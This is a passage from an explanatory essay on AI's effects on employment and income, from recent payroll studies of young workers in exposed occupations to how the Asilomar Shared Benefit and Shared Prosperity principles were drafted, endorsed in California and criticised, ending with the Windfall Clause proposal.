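The AI researchers at Asilomar thought McAfee underestimated the pace of change. He expected work to be plentiful for at least another decade, and that decade is nearly over. Brynjolfsson, who now directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and his co-authors have been measuring how employment has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers.

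In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. Experienced workers in the most exposed occupations have done about as well as their peers in other occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in highly exposed occupations is about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

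The 19% figure is the gap in employment between the exposed group and the comparison group, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. For every 100 workers at the start, the exposed group now has 89 and the comparison group has 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Most of the adjustment has come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

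Some features of the pattern are consistent with AI being a cause. The declines are in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to support their own work. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge a textbook can teach, and experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on practice. The gap also remains after the researchers exclude technology firms and control for interest rates and remote work.

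Brynjolfsson and colleagues still say they cannot determine whether AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Their estimates depend more on the choice of method when they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

Other studies have had different results. Johnston and Makridis, cited in a June 2026 summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Their data end in 2024, before the gap reached its present size, and a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. Tucker, cited in the same summary, found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers just after ChatGPT appeared, though after adjustment some of that decline may have begun earlier.

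So far McAfee has been closer to right about the total number of jobs. If AI is indeed behind the gap, the technologists were right that computers would not stay within routine work. Formal knowledge covers much more than the step-by-step procedures on which McAfee's evidence rested, including much of what people go to university to learn.

Brynjolfsson has become more cautious. His 2017 slides quoted a forecast that AI would affect cognitive jobs much as robots had affected manufacturing jobs. He now says nobody knows whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. The comparison with manufacturing may still be useful, because there, too, much of the change came through reduced hiring, which can shrink an occupation for years without many layoffs. Autor and colleagues found that in places exposed to Chinese imports, 56% of manufacturing's long decline came from fewer young people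 entering the industry.

The number of bank tellers, whom Brynjolfsson discussed in his keynote, grew before it fell, so stable employment totals are weak evidence about what happens later. The rise in employment among experienced workers today could also be temporary, or it could last if the skills they gained through practice are hard for machines to replace.

### Lower pay or fewer openings

The robot studies partly support McAfee's view that pay drops before jobs disappear, but the evidence on AI so far does not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the labor market has adjusted mainly through employment and hardly through base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares.

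These figures could miss some of the downward mobility he described. Suppose a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst takes a job in a hotel. She earns less than she would have as an analyst, but she is not unemployed and pay in both occupations is unchanged. Finding such losses would require following people from one occupation to another, as economists have done for the China shock.

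The age pattern also partly resembles Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, in which better machines hurt the young and help the old. Experienced workers do seem to have more protection from AI than beginners. But the model's lasting damage passes from one generation to the next, and three and a half years of payroll records cover too short a period to test that.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries which adopted more robots paid a smaller share of their income to workers, as Brynjolfsson's account of capital-biased change would predict. The cause of labour's falling share is less clear in the economy as a whole. Houseman cites research that attributes capital's growing share of income to firms moving labour-intensive work abroad and to rising markups, the margin between price and cost. A company with little competition can pay its workers a smaller share of its income even if it buys no robots.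 Taxes on capital would reach the owners in either case, but competition policy, which was also on Brynjolfsson's list, would matter more if markups are the cause.

### Restoring work or sharing income

McAfee wanted to keep people in work, while Sachs was readier to let work shrink and share the income. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether people who lose one kind of work find another. In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used Census Bureau records to follow individual American workers from 2000 to 2019. They found that places exposed to Chinese imports eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but the workers who had been there at the start did not, on average, share in the recovery.

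The new jobs were mostly in services such as shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, and they went disproportionately to women, immigrants and people who had been children when the shock began. Factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing. They were also less likely to move to another area. Many stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly.

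This is a bad sign for remedies that rely on people changing occupations in mid-career, including the retraining plans popular at Asilomar, though it does not test any particular programme. It also makes national job totals a poor guide to who needs help. McAfee's slide of possible remedies included a trade war, but according to Autor and colleagues, tariffs appear to do little to reduce joblessness in the regions that lost industry.

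McAfee objected to a UBI because participants in the Seattle and Denver trials worked fewer hours. Such trials measure how much people choose to work when work is available. Most people around the participants still had jobs, and the payments were too small a part of the economy to change what employers paid. If employers no longer wanted most people's labour, society would lose very little if people offered fewer hours. The old trials could not show what happens to families or towns in that situation, and neither could a new one unless it took place after the jobs had gone.

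The EITC has the opposite weakness, because for the lowest earners the credit falls when earnings fall. Under a simplified credit of 40 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives another $4,000. If her wage halves, the credit drops to $2,000, so she gets less help when she needs more. Evidence that a wage credit draws people into work today would depend on employers being ready to hire them.

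Trials cannot reproduce a collapse in the demand for labour, so economists have to study it with models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) ask what insurance people would buy if they did not yet know whether they would be workers or inventors. They would want cover against machines making their labour worthless, under which the winners would pay the losers. Nobody can buy such a policy, partly because it is hard to write a contract about an invention that does not exist yet. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that redistribution substitutes for the missing insurance and should not count as interference in a market that would otherwise work well. They accept that redistribution has a limit, because inventors who had to give up all their gains would have little reason to invent.

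In their model, machines can fully replace workers, so the economy can produce labour in any quantity. The gains then go to whatever remains scarce, such as land. A government can tax land heavily without reducing its supply, and could use the revenue to compensate everyone who loses. Sachs's tax on machines is riskier, because people can respond by building fewer of them.

Korinek and Stiglitz also partly support McAfee. If a worker's output is worth less than it costs to live, she cannot survive on what an employer would pay. This is the limit Leontief had in mind when he wrote about cutting the horse's oats. She then needs public support whether or not she works. But because jobs can give people meaning as well as money, Korinek and Stiglitz think it may be better to subsidise jobs than to hand out income, unless society's attitude to work changes. They leave aside the politics of getting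 the winners to pay, which they say might be the harder question.

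## From the session to the Shared Benefit and Shared Prosperity principles

Korinek and Stiglitz set aside the question of how to get AI's winners to pay. At Asilomar, people with a good chance of being among those winners endorsed two sentences on sharing the gains, which became numbers 14 and 15 of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The full list appears in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the record of a California resolution. The Shared Benefit principle reads, "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The Shared Prosperity principle says that "the economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly" in order "to benefit all of humanity".

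A society could satisfy either principle without the other. A free app that diagnoses skin cancer could meet Shared Benefit by helping billions of people, but it would not meet Shared Prosperity if a few shareholders kept all the profit. If a government then taxed the shareholders and sent everyone a cheque, but only large companies could use the most capable AI systems, people would share the money without gaining much power.

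Conn (2018) reports in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* that the AI researcher Susan Craw took Shared Benefit to apply to AI technologies as a whole. Her reading is sensible, because otherwise a program for treating a rare disease would break the principle.

### How FLI drafted the principles

By its own account, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began by compiling a long list of views from published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, then looked for overlaps and simplified the list. Before the conference, it surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new list, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of them.

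In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said he signed the principles because they were "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier sets. Sharing AI's benefits was a common idea, so it was probably on the list before the conference, though FLI does not identify which principles the groups added.

How much influence the economists could have had on the group discussions depends partly on when the groups met. Bart Selman, a computer scientist on the organising committee, remembered "lunch time discussions" in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), and Alexander described a lunch session on Slate Star Codex, but neither gave the day. Conn's timetable has breakout sessions straight after lunch on both Friday and Saturday. Groups meeting on Friday would have heard Brynjolfsson's morning keynote but not McAfee or Sachs, who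 spoke later that afternoon, while groups meeting on Saturday would have heard all three. Alexander wrote that the debate came "in the end", which suggests Saturday, but his notes are not strictly chronological.

### What the economists may have contributed

Principle 2 matches the wording of the economics session most closely. It calls for research on several questions, including how to grow prosperity through automation "while maintaining people's resources and purpose", which is almost the question FLI set for the economics afternoon. Two of the other three questions in Principle 2 closely resemble the titles of later sessions, on making AI robust and on updating the law, so the organisers probably used the same questions for the programme and the principle.

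If so, Brynjolfsson, who helped to organise the conference and used the same question as his subtitle, may have influenced the text before the conference began. That would explain a phrase in Principle 2, but not who wrote the two principles on sharing.

The best evidence that the talks made an impression is Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017). Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, named the economists as a highlight of the conference, singled out Sachs's presentation and said he tended to agree with much of it. He liked that the economists' data showed the effects of automation so far and hinted at what might follow. Later in the interview he defended the Shared Prosperity principle, saying that dignity and justice "mean wealth is redistributed".

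Sachs would have agreed with Bengio, but Bengio did not say that Sachs had persuaded him. He explained his view by calling himself "a very progressive person", which suggests he already held it. Lin also named Sachs among his favourite speakers, yet he had doubts about Shared Benefit. The economists clearly had an appreciative audience, but in its account, FLI credits no speaker or panel with either principle. It also does not seem to have published the drafts that could show whether the wording changed after the talks.

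### Sharing as a safety measure

Bengio also thought that sharing AI's gains would make AI safer. He argued that people in a violent and unequal society are more likely to use AI irresponsibly or maliciously for personal gain, so he considered broad benefit "very central to the safety question".

The argument is plausible for people who might misuse AI out of poverty or resentment, but less obviously so for a rich company that cuts corners to get richer. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, gave a better argument for that case in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017). He said a developer has reason to race ahead at the expense of safety only if it expects a disproportionate share of the benefits.

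Some invented numbers show how this could work. A company expects to gain 100 if it builds a powerful system before its rival. Skipping safety tests raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20. It also adds a 5% risk of an accident that would cost the company 100, an expected loss of 5, so the company skips the tests. If the winner could keep only 20 of the 100, skipping the tests would bring an expected gain of 4 and the same expected loss of 5, so the company would do better to run them.

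The company must believe that it will really have to share, though. A principle that nobody enforces leaves the prize at 100.

### What the wording leaves out

Neither principle mentions taxes, transfers, ownership or jobs, and Shared Prosperity sets no minimum for how much people should receive. A politician could therefore defend either a small transfer or an equal split of the gains as broad sharing. In the earlier example of ten people, new technology added 20 to total income but left six workers poorer. A transfer of 9 from the winners would leave those six better off than at the start by a total of 3, compared with 12 if the gains were split equally.

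Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, supported Shared Prosperity but wanted to reword it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Guruduth Banavar Interview*, he proposed that prosperity from AI should be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". This would change the meaning considerably, because people can be given an opportunity without getting a share of the prosperity. For example, giving a truck driver who loses her job a free place on a coding course would meet Banavar's wording, even if nobody hired her afterwards.

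Other supporters disagreed about the remedy too. Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, linked the principle to the company's work on education and retraining, as Conn (2017) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*. Selman wanted the benefits to be shared but thought society had to decide how. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expected all jobs to disappear and saw shared prosperity as people's only chance of being provided for.

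Attendees approved FLI's wording rather than Banavar's, but that wording did not commit them to redistribution. McAfee and Sachs could both endorse "shared broadly", with McAfee meaning better education and a larger EITC and Sachs meaning a tax on capital.

The 90% threshold helps explain why the text leaves so much open. Suppose that 75 of 100 attendees would support a principle on taxing AI profits, 80 would support one on retraining, and 95 would support "shared broadly". Only "shared broadly" would pass, although large majorities supported the two more specific principles. The threshold also allowed any group slightly larger than a tenth of the attendees to block a proposal. There is no evidence that company employees used this power against a principle on taxation, or that anyone proposed one.

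Alexander's reaction fits such a process. He described most of the principles as "generic platitudes", such as the idea that AI's benefits should go to everybody, and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. But his girlfriend told him that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows", though he did not record which principles they were arguing about.

### Objections and Greene's defence

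Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that prosperity was not reaching enough people and thought this was fracturing societies. He doubted that the problem was specific to AI, because the same could be said of most technologies. His objection matters in practice because if a hospital buys scheduling software that uses AI and hires more surgeons in the same year, nobody can say exactly how much of its extra income came from AI. A tax on all income from capital, like the one Sachs favoured, avoids this difficulty. Walsh still expected AI to make inequality worse, especially if it took people's jobs and left the wealth with the owners of the robots.

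Lin objected that Shared Benefit implied consequentialism, the moral theory that the right choice is the one with the best overall results. Consequentialists may have to accept severe harm to a few people if it does enough good for everyone else, whereas a theory of rights could rule that harm out.

The phrase "as many people as possible" does raise this problem. Suppose one policy helps 900 people and harms 100, while another helps 800 and harms nobody. If only the number of people helped matters, a government should choose the first. The other principles make that conclusion harder to defend, because Shared Prosperity refers to all of humanity and Principle 11 requires AI to be compatible with human dignity and rights. Lin's objection is therefore stronger against Shared Benefit alone than against the whole list.

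John Havens, who ran an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, liked Shared Benefit but said that without further qualification it was "purely aspirational". In Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), he argued that the pursuit of GDP growth favours companies that can afford new technology, so the benefits will not reach as many people as possible. He wanted the principle to cover people regardless of wealth and to address the differences between developed and developing countries.

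Havens also suggested a way to measure whether AI was benefiting humanity. Developers could choose, say, ten indicators from sources such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers more than GDP, and try to improve them. If they failed, it would at least be visible. The choice of indicators would still matter a great deal, since average life satisfaction can rise while the poorest people become less satisfied. Havens recognised too that the more universal a principle is, the less specific and practical it tends to be.

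Greene accepted that the principles had to be general and were not legally binding, but he thought their timing made them valuable. He expected that someone would eventually control very powerful AI, and he saw Shared Benefit as a way to tell that person or company in advance, "It's not yours." He compared AI to clean air and water, which many people regard as a common inheritance rather than the property of whoever gets to them first.

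He based this on the "veil of ignorance", an idea he credited to John Rawls and John Harsanyi. On this view, an arrangement is fair if people would choose it without knowing who they were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would lead in AI, so most people could comfortably agree to share. Greene wanted to establish the expectation of sharing before anyone had a strong selfish reason to reject it.

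This is a good reason to make promises early, and it partly answers the charge that the principles are platitudes, because a future winner may find it awkward to disown a sentence that everyone accepts today. But owners and workers could predict their own positions much better than rival companies could. A home health aide in 2017 could be fairly sure that she would never own a leading AI laboratory, and an investor in several laboratories could expect to gain whichever one won. An expectation of sharing is also weak protection once a great deal of money is at stake. Lin thought norms were much better than nothing, but warned of "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

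### California's endorsement

On 30 August 2018 the California Senate voted 39 to 0 for ACR 215, a resolution endorsing all 23 Asilomar principles, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who led the effort, said it would strengthen California's competitive edge in AI while spreading the benefits widely. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

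In 2023 the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The Senate sent it to a committee, where it stalled, and CalMatters lists it as failed. The 2018 resolution remained the state's only endorsement of the two principles.

These votes are weak evidence about support for redistribution, because legislators could vote yes without raising a tax or paying for a benefit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for members, describes the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 mentions profits. The analysis also lists four other AI bills from that session, which dealt with automated decisions and with state bodies to oversee or study AI. None was about sharing income.

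### The critique of the Asilomar process

In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), the Canadian academics Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan object to both the content of the principles and the way FLI produced them. They compare the process with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, arguing that in both cases technical experts met by invitation and set the terms of a debate that the public could join only afterwards. They think FLI's process also strengthened industry's control of AI policy and promoted longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to protecting people in the distant future.

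Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned that its approach would come too late for a field that company scientists already dominated. AI in 2017 was much closer to that point than genetics had been in 1975. Both economics panels at FLI's conference included technology executives, but neither had a trade unionist or anyone speaking for workers whose jobs were at risk.

Some of the paper's details are wrong. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, but FLI's list has about 160 names. They also say the AI critic Meredith Whittaker was absent, but FLI names her in the group photograph. The smaller attendance strengthens their main point, because fewer people approved a text about the interests of all humanity. Their claim that the conference concentrated on existential risk is less convincing, because FLI devoted the first afternoon to jobs and income.

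They complain that the Shared Benefit principle doesn't indicate how its aim could be achieved in an unequal world. They propose, among other things, moving the profits of AI development from private owners to "public commons". This is compatible with Shared Prosperity but much closer to a policy than that principle is.

### From a principle to a mechanism

The California resolutions quote both principles in full. FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, also cites the Asilomar list, but Blue and Hogan note that it singles out the principle on planning for profound change, not those on sharing. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, came from a separate conference at the same venue and has a different subject.

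The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, resembles Shared Prosperity but includes a mechanism for sharing the gains. An AI company would make a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. For example, a company might promise 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, the company would owe nothing until its profit passed $1 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, it would owe $100 billion.

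The reasoning is close to Greene's, because a promise is easiest to make while the windfall is still unlikely. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the proposal, had attended the Asilomar conference, though that does not show that the idea came from there. The clause would bind only companies that chose to sign, and it would pay out only if one of them became extraordinarily profitable. If thousands of ordinary firms each used AI to replace a few payroll clerks, their combined gains could be just as large, but none of them would owe anything.
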